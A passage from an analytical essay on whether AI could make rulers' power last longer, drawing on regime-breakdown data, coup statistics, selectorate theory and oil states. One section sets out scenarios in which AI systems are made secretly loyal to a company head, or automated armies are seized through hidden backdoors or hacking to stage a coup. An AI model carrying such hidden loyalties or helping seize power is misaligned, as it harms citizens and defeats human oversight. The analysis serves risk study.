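Opponents would have longer to respond if AI changed society slowly, as Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued it would in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. A normal technology in their sense can still have large effects, as electricity and the internet did. They contrast this view with the idea of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species.

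In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan divides AI's effect on the economy into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and finally the reorganisation of work, which he expects to take decades. Factories were similarly slow to reorganise around electricity. Owners first swapped steam engines for electric generators, which did not work well. It took about 40 years to learn to lay out factories around the assembly line, with power wherever workers needed it, and to change training, hiring and labour law to match.

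If AI follows the same course, no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly give its owner power. Narayanan disputes the idea that the first country to reach some milestone in AI will collect the economic rewards, because those depend on the slow work that comes afterwards. During that time, rulers would still need people, and the usual causes of decay would still remove rulers from power. If they lost their positions at the same rate as Chinese emperors, whose half-life was 10 years, 15 out of 16 would be gone within 40 years, though some of their regimes might survive to benefit.

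The rapid progress of 2026 has not changed the basic view. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects on society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast it transforms society. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which Narayanan said in July could make his framework stop working. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see existing institutions as an important source of stability, though in need of serious reform.

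People who expect faster change deny that human organisations will remain the bottleneck. AGI could staff new organisations from the start, with no workers to retrain and no old factory to rearrange. A ruler would not have to wait for the whole economy to adopt AI. Replacing enough soldiers and police with AI would make a coup less likely, and a dictator could ignore many of the rules that slow adoption elsewhere. Such a ruler could also benefit from legislatures and courts being slow to respond. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the speed, the decades they describe would eventually end, so their view is much better evidence about rulers in the 2030s than in the 2080s.

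### How much past failures prove

Nobody has ever held a dominant position forever, and this could have two explanations. Perhaps only a few things bring rulers down, and nobody has yet been able to prevent all of them. Or perhaps new threats appear whenever rulers deal with the old ones. Every past ruler would have fallen in either case, so to tell which is true, it helps to look at what happened when someone removed a cause of such falls.

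Some cases suggest that new causes of decay appear. An American fleet arrived in Japan after the country had nearly eliminated guns at home. Programmers who add a feature to meet a new demand often entangle the code in ways that make the next feature harder to add. In *Directed Culture Trials*, Hanson writes that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. But some causes might disappear for good, such as foreign armies under a lasting world government.

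Even a few new causes would make a large difference. If AI removed a share s of the hazard λ, and new causes brought back a fraction r of what it had removed, the remaining hazard would be

λ[1 − s(1 − r)]

If nine tenths of the Chinese emperors' hazard of a reign ending were removed and nothing replaced it, the mean reign would be 144 years. If new causes restored a tenth of the removed hazard, the mean would fall to 76 years, and if they restored half, it would fall to 26.

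The historical record also cannot rule out causes too rare to have appeared in it. Under the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in n years, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n a year. Wang's dynasties add up to 3,430 years of rule, so a cause that never ended a single reign could still have had a hazard of almost 0.0009 a year. That hazard alone would leave a position with only a 42% chance of lasting a thousand years, far short of lock-in. But the position would last about 1,140 years on average, roughly eighty times as long as a typical emperor's reign.

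## How rulers, regimes and states have actually fallen

More than half of China's emperors left the throne by dying naturally. Modern regimes rarely end with the natural death of a leader, which is the least common of the thirteen categories into which researchers have sorted regime breakdowns since the French Revolution. A technology that kept rulers alive could therefore keep many of them in power longer but do little to prolong their regimes. How far AI could slow the decay of power depends on what has most often brought down rulers, regimes and states, and the causes differ among the three.

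The largest body of evidence on regimes is the Historical Regimes Data, which Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) presented in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*. The journal version (Knutsen, Djuve and Wig, 2020) covers more than 2,000 regimes in 197 polities from 1789 to 2016. The polities include sovereign states, colonies and partly self-governing territories, such as Hungary under the Austro-Hungarian monarchy.

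### When a regime counts as over

Djuve and colleagues count a regime as over when the rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power change substantially. If the formal rules are a façade, the informal ones count instead. For example, if a constitution provides for elections but a group of officers picks the president, the regime is the arrangement among the officers, and it ends when a very different group takes over. An ordinary election defeat in a democracy doesn't end a regime, and neither does lowering the voting age from 20 to 18. Giving women the vote does, provided that elections really decide who governs.

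The periods covered for all the polities total about 34,700 years. Dividing that by the some 1,900 regimes in the 2018 version gives an average of roughly 18 years each, including regimes that had not yet ended. Individual regimes vary widely around that average. The Tokugawa shogunate ruled Japan from 1615 to 1868, while General Alberto Natusch ruled Bolivia for 16 days in 1979. Sweden has had 7 regimes since 1789, and Bolivia has had 45 since 1784.

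Regimes last longer under a stricter definition of regime change. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It counts a regime as over when the group from which leaders can come changes. By that definition, Iran had one regime for 53 years, from 1925 until the Shah fled in 1979. Djuve and colleagues split the same period into three regimes of about 16, 12 and 25 years, because they think the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953 each changed how the country was governed. They also count the ten weeks between the Shah's flight and the founding of the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. For the countries and years that both data sets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 487 autocracies and democracies,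 so the average regime in the Djuve data lasts about half as long.

Other researchers treat an autocracy as over only when the country becomes a democracy. Geddes and colleagues show that this definition doubles or nearly doubles the typical lifetime, because more than half of the autocracies that fell gave way to another autocracy. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) simulates countries that start as complete autocracies, and the median country takes 69 years to cross to the democratic side of a 21-point scale. The median democracy in the same simulations lasts 244 years.

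| What counts as the end | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|
| Opponents or insiders oust the dictator | about 7 years (average) |
| The ruling group of an autocracy loses control, 1946–2010 | 14 years (median) |
| The rules for choosing leaders change substantially, all regimes since 1789 | about 18 years (average) |
| An autocratic country becomes a democracy | 23 or 28 years (median), depending on the index |
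| A complete autocracy becomes a democracy, in simulations | 69 years (median) |

The 18-year figure is higher than the 14-year one, despite the looser definition, partly because it is an average and not a median. A claim that AI would double the life of "a dictatorship" could mean an increase from 7 years to 14 or from 69 to 138.

The gap between how often dictators lose power and how often their regimes fall also depends on the type of regime. In monarchies, about 5% of rulers lose power each year, not counting natural deaths and foreign invasions, but only about 2% of regimes fall. In military dictatorships, 16–20% of leaders lose power each year and about 13% of regimes fall. In personalist dictatorships, where one man decides policy and appointments, the two rates are similar because the regime usually falls with him. Protecting the ruler from his colleagues would therefore do more to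 preserve a personalist regime than a monarchy, which can replace its king.

### Coups, invasions and revolts

Djuve and colleagues assign a main cause to the end of each regime. Coups are the most common cause if military coups are counted together with coups by civilians, such as courtiers or members of a ruling party. The next most common is change guided by the incumbents themselves, excluding changes that made the country more democratic. Defeat in war, foreign intervention, popular uprisings, self-coups and civil wars are less common. The assassination of a leader outside a coup is almost as rare a cause as a leader's natural death.

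*Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, a short article by Djuve, Knutsen and Wig from early 2020, attributes roughly 50% of regime breakdowns to coups and foreign interventions combined, and only about 5% to popular revolts. The 5% figure probably understates the effect of mass protests, because when protests lead the army to remove a president, the coders have to choose either the uprising or the coup as the main cause, even though the coup might not have happened without the protests.

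The coding is also uncertain. To test it, a second coder independently coded six Latin American countries, most of which the researchers expected to be difficult. The two coders agreed on both the end date and the cause for 39 of the 52 regimes, and on the date but not the cause for another five. The shares are reliable enough to show that coups matter far more than revolts, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

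Coups account for an even larger share of the dictators who were forced out. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes those who died naturally in office or left under constitutional rules. Coups removed 205 of the 303, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratise 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. The insiders who carry out coups are the people whom AI soldiers and officials might replace.

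### Changes that incumbents made themselves

Some regimes ended because their own leaders changed the rules. *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve 2021) divides these changes into three groups. Some incumbents made the country more democratic, as the transitional government of Honduras did in 2010. Some carried out self-coups, as Alexander Lukashenko did in Belarus in 1996 with constitutional amendments that consolidated his personal rule. The third and largest group of changes made the country neither clearly more nor clearly less democratic. It includes replacing a monarchy with a republic, merging kingdoms, changing the rules of succession, granting a colony self-rule, and Charles de Gaulle's founding of the French Fifth Republic.

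The end of a regime is therefore a poor measure of lost power. Lukashenko ended a regime and came out stronger. If AI made self-coups easier, the data would include more regime breakdowns even as the people running those regimes became harder to remove.

Since the mid-1990s, incumbents have guided more than half of all regime changes. Their reasons matter here because AI might remove them. Djuve describes these changes as reactions to instability. A government that faces protests or a failing economy may open up the political system, restructure it or tighten its control. In Zambia, President Kenneth Kaunda allowed multiparty elections in 1991 after years of economic crisis and growing opposition. Peru's president Alberto Fujimori also faced an economic crisis, and responded in 1992 with a self-coup. Across the data set, crises made self-coups and other non-democratic changes more likely,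 but Djuve found no systematic link between crises and democratisation led by incumbents.

Some rulers make concessions under threat and reverse them once the threat has passed. *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival* (Nygård and Knutsen, 2015) describes how Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaïre, faced unrest, army mutinies and shrinking funds for patronage in 1991. He legalised other parties, promised free elections and entered a coalition government. A couple of years later, when the country was calmer and he had strengthened his support in the army, he reversed course. A ruler with an army of loyal machines might never have made such concessions.

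Whether rulers negotiate also depends on what they expect to happen to them after they lose power. Geddes and colleagues found that, among dictators who fell along with their regimes, 60% escaped death, prison and exile when a democracy followed, but only 27% did when another autocracy followed. Personalist dictators fared worst, and force of some kind ended more than 80% of their regimes. They have strong reasons to hold on as long as they can, so they would probably be among the keenest buyers of any technology that helped them do it.

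### Poverty, recessions and half-democracy

Djuve and colleagues also estimated which conditions made a breakdown more likely in the following year. The strongest pattern was that regimes mixing democratic and autocratic features were the most at risk. On an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1, the risk peaks at about 0.3. Their estimates imply that the odds of breakdown at that level are about twice as high as at 0 and about 18 times as high as at 0.9. One explanation is that a half-democratic government cannot repress its opponents as thoroughly as an autocracy can, but also denies them the fair chance of winning power that they would have in a democracy.

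If AI made repression easier, a half-democratic government might gain the most. It could stay half-democratic and suppress its opponents more effectively, or move towards full autocracy, where the risk is lower. But that move is itself dangerous, since a substantial change to the rules would by definition end the regime, and a failed attempt could also bring down the leader.

Income has a smaller effect. Each doubling of income per person is associated with about 12% lower odds of breakdown, and a tenfold increase with odds about a third lower. If AI made a country ten times richer and this pattern held, an average regime would last about 27 years instead of 18. The pattern might not hold, because the estimate is not statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between countries. Higher income does seem to protect regimes against popular uprisings, with odds about 37%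 lower for each doubling, but uprisings cause few breakdowns.

Regimes are also more likely to fall when growth is slow. A fall of five percentage points in the growth rate is associated with about 8% higher odds of regime change since 1789, and about 23% higher odds since 1946. Faster growth made coups and uprisings less likely, but not changes guided by incumbents. An AI boom might therefore stabilise regimes, while a financial crash or mass unemployment caused by AI could destabilise them.

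### States and empires

A state can outlive many regimes, as France has since 1789, so states fall less often than regimes and for different reasons. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 324 premodern states from five millennia, the risk of a state ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few to last for millennia.

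Hanson cites the study as evidence of rot. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a summary of the study, lists environmental damage and growing inequality among the processes that might weaken a state as it ages. Both have had time to build up in a state that has lasted two centuries, so a drought or an invasion may bring down an old state that would have survived the same shock when it was young. Regimes seem to follow a different course. Djuve and colleagues note that they are typically most fragile when they are new. A new regime has to survive opposition from people who remember how to live without it.

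The research on empires points to a constant risk instead. The 220-year average comes from Samuel Arbesman, who found in 2011 that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires roughly followed the exponential curve. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean lifetime was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the 207 that an exponential curve with that mean would give. A statistical test found no significant departure from the curve (p = 0.71).

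That test is weaker than it looks because Ciliberti took the mean of the curve from the same data that he then compared with it, which makes a good fit more likely. His list also treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Splitting Rome in the same way would leave fewer very old empires. Records may also omit many states that collapsed within a few years, which would make young states look safer than they were and could produce some of the rise that Scheffer and colleagues found.

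The two findings disagree mostly about a state's early years. In Scheffer's data, the risk of falling stops rising after two centuries. After that, a state's age no longer affects its risk, which matches what Ciliberti found for empires. Neither finding shows the risk falling towards zero, as lock-in would require. If empires fall at a constant rate and last 298 years on average, an empire has only a 3.5% chance of lasting a thousand years.

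Size did not protect empires either. Ciliberti measured an empire's size by how many modern countries its territory included. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half, then stayed at that size until they collapsed. Longer-lived empires usually shrank over the last fifth of their lives but were still large when they fell.

*Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) offers a possible explanation for such sudden collapses. In its mathematical model, a state is least stable when its leading faction is strongest. The factions contribute to a common pool, and each gets back a share that depends on its influence. Factions with more resources gain more influence, so the leading faction takes a growing share. A faction that rebels suffers losses but gains political standing, and eventually one of the weaker factions finds rebellion worthwhile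 and stops contributing. The pool shrinks, others find that they too would be better off leaving, and the state falls apart quickly.

Lawson and Oak did not fit the model to data, and they chose historical examples that matched it, such as the break-up of Alexander the Great's empire at its height. In the model, collapse spreads because each rebel takes resources away from everyone who stays. AI would have to weaken this effect to slow the collapse. If the leader's machines produced most of the resources, a rebellion by human factions would hardly reduce them, and the others would have less reason to follow.

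### Whether power was already decaying more slowly

Regimes became more stable well before modern AI existed. Djuve and colleagues looked for years in which the worldwide rate of regime breakdown changed, and found periods of frequent breakdown from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995. A calmer period followed each, and the second was still under way when their data ended. If dictators last longer in the 2030s than they did in the 1970s, AI may not be the reason.

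During the first calm period, from 1880 to the First World War, no more than 5% of regimes broke down in any year. The war then brought down so many that the rate just after it came close to the roughly 20% of 1848, when revolutions swept Europe. A single global shock can raise the risk of breakdown for many regimes at once, so three quiet decades are weak evidence of lasting stability.

Coups have also declined since their peak in the 1960s and 1970s. But Djuve and colleagues warned in 2020 against assuming that they were over, because military coups had almost vanished in the 1860s and become more common again a decade later. Soldiers then seized power in Mali in August 2020, Guinea in 2021, Burkina Faso in 2022, and Niger and Gabon in 2023.

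Part of the change since the Cold War is in the kinds of autocracy that exist. Military dictatorships were short-lived, and they became less common from the 1980s, which on its own would raise the average lifetime of autocracies. But the share of personalist dictatorships has grown steadily, and they do not last long either. The median lifetime for the two types together is eight years. Popular movements have had mixed success. Fewer than a third of the communist regimes of 1988 survived the upheavals that followed, whereas two thirds of the autocracies in the Middle East and North Africa had survived the Arab Spring by 2014. Syria's regime was among the Arab survivors, but rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

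The most durable modern autocracies came out of violent revolutions. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that the revolutionary struggle left countries such as China, Cuba and Vietnam with a united ruling elite and a loyal army, and destroyed the churches, landowners and other independent groups that could have organised resistance. Other dictators have found these conditions hard to copy. AI might supply at least a loyal army without a revolution. The Soviet Union had all three advantages but still collapsed after its leader began to reform it.

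### Which of these causes AI could remove

It is easiest to imagine AI suppressing popular uprisings, through surveillance and automated policing, but uprisings cause few breakdowns. Coups matter far more, and AI could make them either rarer or easier. Foreign intervention would remain a threat as long as rival powers had AI of their own. Droughts and earthquakes would still happen, though a richer state might cope with them better.

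The table applies the formula for competing causes to an average regime of 18 years, on the same assumptions as for the Chinese emperors.

| Causes removed | Share of breakdowns | Average regime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18 years |
| Popular revolts | 5% | 19 years |
| Four fifths of coups and foreign interventions | 40% | 30 years |
| All coups and foreign interventions | 50% | 36 years |
| All of these and popular revolts | 55% | 40 years |
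| All of these and nine tenths of everything else | 95.5% | 400 years |

Ending coups would help individual dictators more than their regimes. Coups made up 68% of the exits that Svolik counted, so without coups, the average time before someone forced a dictator out would roughly triple, although many dictators would die of natural causes first.

Whether the average regime would last 400 years rather than 40 depends largely on why incumbents guide regime changes themselves. If they do so mainly because they fear a coup or an uprising, removing those threats would prevent most of these changes, and regimes could last for centuries. If they often do so because they want more power or believe in reform, regimes would keep ending even when nobody could force them to. Djuve's findings support both explanations, since crises made self-coups more likely but did not explain why incumbents democratised.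 Even if regimes lasted 400 years on average, each would have only about an 8% chance of lasting a thousand.

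## Whether rulers would still need soldiers, officials and workers

Insiders can bring down a ruler because no ruler governs alone. Other people collect the taxes, guard the palace and run the ports, and they can stop doing these jobs or do them for someone else. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue in *Going, going, gone?* that these people's compliance matters more to a ruler than having the most weapons. General Ne Win ruled Burma for 19 years despite many armed rebellions in outlying regions, then resigned in 1988 when he faced a largely peaceful uprising.

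*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments provide schools for everyone and let most adults take part in politics partly because they need their citizens. Even totalitarian states need people to staff the security services. If machines could do all this work, a ruler would have less reason to please people and less to fear if they refused to cooperate.

### Selectorate theory

The formal theory in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system with two numbers. The selectorate, S, is the number of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, S is the electorate, and W depends on the voting rules. In a one-party state, S might be the party's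 members and W a small group of powerful officials.

The size of W affects how a leader spends money. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs 10 supporters, each could get $100 in cash instead, and they would prefer that. If the leader needs 100 supporters, each would get only $10, and they would prefer the public good. The two options are equal at 50 supporters.

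The ratio W/S affects loyalty. A challenger can promise his supporters anything, but once in power he will choose the people he likes best, and no supporter can be sure of being chosen. Each supporter's chance of a place in the new coalition is W/S. When a few generals rule with the help of a party of millions, each general is easy to replace and has a lot to lose by switching sides.

A simplified version of the model, in which all rewards are private, shows how much this helps the leader. Suppose the leader has R to spend each year and pays each supporter g, and that supporters value next year's pay at δ times this year's. A challenger can offer them the whole budget in his first year, or R/W each, followed by a W/S chance of receiving g in every later year. Supporters stay loyal if

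g/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + (W/S) × δg/(1 − δ)

so the smallest share of the budget that the leader has to pay out is

Wg/R = (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

If δ is 0.9, a leader with a W/S of 0.9 has to pay out 53% of the budget. The share falls to 18% at a W/S of 0.5 and to 10% at 0.01. The leader can keep the rest or save it for an emergency.

The theory fits the broad pattern of how long leaders stay in power. Autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders, according to an Independent Institute review of the group's 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The statistical evidence has been more controversial. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised some of the book's tests in 2008. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted that they had handled the control variables badly, but maintained, based on new tests, that the size of W does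 predict what governments provide.

*Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) points out that supporters are loyal because they expect the payments to continue. If the leader looks likely to fall or die soon, they start looking for someone else to pay them. Leaders who fear an uprising tend to widen their coalition, and those who fear a coup tend to purge it.

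### When the coalition shrinks towards zero

A ruler who replaced officers and officials with AI would be purging them without recruiting anyone in their place. Some of the remaining supporters might welcome this at first. If the ruler in the example above cut his coalition from 10 people to 5, each remaining member could receive $200 instead of $100. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that coalition members can support a purge as long as they are not its victims. A ruler might therefore be able to automate the state in stages, each time with the help of people he meant to replace later.

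But those people might realise that they were about to be replaced. A general who expects a machine to take his job next year has no future payments to lose by switching sides, so the ruler would have to match everything a challenger could offer him now. A challenger who credibly promised to stop the automation could offer even more. A ruler might therefore be in the most danger while he is replacing his generals but still needs them.

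Once W, the number of supporters a ruler needs, reaches zero, the theory no longer gives a useful answer. In the model, a challenger wins by reducing the ruler's supporters to fewer than W and finding at least W supporters of his own. A ruler can't have fewer than zero supporters, so if W were zero he could never fall. But a challenger wouldn't need any supporters either. Whether the ruler survived would depend on whose orders the machines obeyed, which the model does not cover.

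### When soldiers refuse

The fall of President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines shows how a few refusals can decide who rules. In February 1986 Marcos claimed victory in an election that observers considered fraudulent. Officers planned to storm his palace, but the head of the armed forces discovered the plot. On 22 February the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, broke with Marcos and took refuge in military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers. Cardinal Jaime Sin asked people over the radio to protect them, and huge crowds filled the avenue outside.

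Marcos still had many more troops than the rebels. On 23 February a column of marines in armoured vehicles set out for the camps, met people praying in the road, and turned back. The next morning, helicopter crews sent against the rebels landed in the rebel camp and joined them. Colonel Braulio Balbas of the marines had artillery and mortars aimed at the rebel headquarters. When his superior ordered him to fire, Balbas stalled by saying he was still positioning the guns. Marcos fled the palace on the evening of 25 February.

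Marcos had enough weapons to win, but he could not get the marines, pilots and gunners to use them. If machines under his control had done those jobs, the crowd in the road would not have saved the rebels.

Similar refusals have accompanied many successful uprisings. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign counted as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Security forces defected on a large scale in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

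Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success were about 46 times higher when security forces defected. For a campaign with a 50% chance of success without defections, that would mean a chance of about 98% with them. This estimate is very imprecise because it comes from only 94 campaigns. The data also do not show whether defections came before the campaigns began to succeed. Soldiers may desert a ruler because he is already losing, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause and effect. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections by the security forces, so a ruler with robot soldiers could still fall if officials or workers stopped cooperating.

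Crabtree and Holbein (2026) repeated and extended the analysis in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They concluded that comparisons between countries do not reliably show peaceful campaigns doing much better than armed ones. This weakens the case for peaceful tactics, but it is little evidence either way on whether a ruler can survive once the army stops obeying.

Resistance campaigns have also become less successful, and robot soldiers played no part in the decline. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010, when only 8% of violent campaigns succeeded. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

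Chenoweth thinks nonviolent movements now succeed less often mainly because they have changed. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010, and recent movements have relied too much on marches and too little on strikes. Governments may also have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. If lower turnout explains most of the decline, movements could recover by organising better, but only while rulers still depend on people who might change sides.

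Some rulers have tried to find soldiers who would not sympathise with a crowd. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy has recruited many of its security personnel from Pakistan and other countries. In 2011 it crushed a mostly Shia protest movement with help from the troops of neighbouring monarchies. Stephan and Chenoweth mention that differences of language, religion and culture might reduce a movement's influence over its opponents. A machine would have no friends or relatives in the crowd, and no fear of trial if the regime fell.

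### Coups with fewer accomplices

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in democracies as well as dictatorships. They focus on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They estimate that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of such systems by 2030 if the systems used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

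A coup could then happen in several ways. In one scenario, an army facing a powerful rival hurries to deploy robot soldiers that follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey. In another, the head of an AI company makes its systems secretly loyal to him, and they pass this loyalty on to the systems they design for the army. A plotter with much better AI than anyone else could also hack military robots or secretly build a new force, which would be possible even if the existing army had automated nothing.

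People plotting a coup would not need to control the whole army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Such small forces succeed when no one else resists. AI workers could also keep the government and economy running through a general strike. Once the new rulers were secure, AI workers could replace the people who had helped them take power.

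How automated armies would affect turnover among rulers depends largely on who can use them. A dictator could use them to get rid of disloyal generals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that they would free dictators from relying on their supporters but could also make coups more likely, because plotters might take control of them through insiders, hidden backdoors or cyberattacks.

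An invented example shows how the two effects could cancel out. Suppose 50 generals could each lead a coup, each would need 50 accomplices, and each accomplice has a 95% chance of keeping the secret. Each plot then has an 8% chance of staying secret (0.95^50), so if all 50 generals plotted, about four plots would go undetected. Now suppose the ruler automates the army, so that only five people could seize control of it, and each would need five accomplices. Each plot now has a 77% chance of staying secret (0.95^5), so if all five people plotted, about four plots would again go undetected, and the ruler would be no safer.

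Rulers might therefore lose power more often at first, and less often later. In the early years of automation, a ruler would have immature systems that were easier to subvert and generals who knew they were about to lose their jobs. Coups removed about two thirds of the dictators who were forced out. If coups became twice as common and nothing else changed, the average time before a dictator was forced out would fall from about 7 years to about 4.

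Even so, each successful plotter would take over the machines and could fix the weakness he had exploited. Coups might then become rarer, unless better AI kept giving plotters new methods. These coups would change who ruled without dispersing power.

Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, train it to refuse to help with coups, and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to seize power. A democracy that did this would recreate the protection that human soldiers now provide. A dictator would not want machines that could refuse his orders, but he might divide control of them to protect himself from plotters, as many dictators have done by keeping rival armies and guards. The people who controlled each part would then form a small winning coalition again.

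*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A regime can imprison a disloyal officer but cannot meaningfully punish an AI agent, and automation would leave more citizens unemployed and resentful. Their resentment would threaten the regime only if they could still disrupt something it needed.

### Rulers who live off oil

Oil states are the closest historical test of what happens when a government doesn't depend on most of its people's work. A government that earns its money from oil can keep taxes low and pay for the loyalty of soldiers and influential families. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people who pay no taxes participate less in politics.

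The best-known test of this idea is the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. The more a country depended on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even after Ross allowed for its income and other characteristics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil states differ from other countries in many ways unrelated to oil, and that some might have been autocratic without it. They therefore followed each country over a much longer period, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. In many of their tests, the countries became slightly more democratic.

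Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating the long period as a whole hid a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Oil wealth began to hinder transitions to democracy only after governments took control of their oil industries. This is plausible, because a ruler cannot rely on profits that go to foreign companies.

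In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes compared each autocracy with itself at different levels of oil income. They found that oil helped regimes survive mainly by making it less likely that a rival autocratic group would overthrow them. Oil income also raised military spending, which may have deterred coups. This is the most relevant result for AI because an automated army would be most useful for preventing coups. It also suggests that oil may prolong a regime without much affecting whether the country democratises.

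Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the "resource curse" argument to AI. Economists use the term for the tendency of some resource-rich countries to do worse than others at improving ordinary people's lives. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn most of their income from AI to have the same weak incentives to improve people's lives. If AI does the work, educating people and keeping them healthy no longer brings in more revenue, and people who add nothing to revenue lose their bargaining power.

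AI could reduce rulers' need for other people much more than oil does. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but rulers still need soldiers, civil servants and oil workers. In Iran, strikes by oil workers had stopped exports by the end of December 1978. The Shah left the country in January, and in February the army declared itself neutral and his government collapsed. AI that could run the oil wells and replace soldiers would have removed the Shah's dependence on both groups. The record of oil states may therefore understate how much AI would help rulers.

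But oil does not have the same effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. A country whose voters and courts were still strong when AI became profitable might likewise tax the profits and share them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, though he calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but severe one. The incentives Drago and Laine describe would also be weak while AI companies still needed educated staff and paying customers.

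### What machines have replaced so far

By late 2026 machines had taken over many tasks from soldiers, police officers and officials, but no large army, police force or civil service could do without most of its people. Machines have gone furthest in replacing front-line soldiers in the war in Ukraine. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots. In July 2025 another brigade reported that its drones and robots had captured Russian soldiers without any infantry. But people still operated and repaired the machines, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine had 880,000 people in its armed forces.

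Unmanned weapons can require many people. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including mechanics and the analysts who studied its video. AI can now do much of the video analysis. Mechanics and the drivers who bring fuel and ammunition are harder to replace because their work is physical and varies from day to day. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but they add that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

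Police forces use facial recognition software and follow suspects with drones, but officers still make the arrests. A ruler who automated surveillance but not arrests would know more about his opponents and still need people willing to detain them.

Governments can automate paperwork more easily. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared tax records with welfare payments and sent people demands for money, mostly without an official checking the calculation. The method was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not advanced AI, yet it removed the clerks who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. Lawyers and judges, whom the scheme had not replaced, forced the government to back down.

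A ruler who had replaced soldiers, officials and workers with AI would still need computer chips, and very few countries can make the most advanced ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the chips. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a small elite that controls the computing and supply chain an AI depends on. In the model, the elite keeps its leverage even over an AI that is not aligned with it, until the AI hardly needs the elite, but the rest of the population has no such protection.

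A ruler who imported chips would not belong fully to that elite, because foreign suppliers could cut him off. He would depend less on his own generals and more on governments and companies abroad. A palace guard can remove a ruler in a night, but an embargo would weaken him slowly because chips can work for years.

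## Whether AI systems would stay loyal to the people who command them

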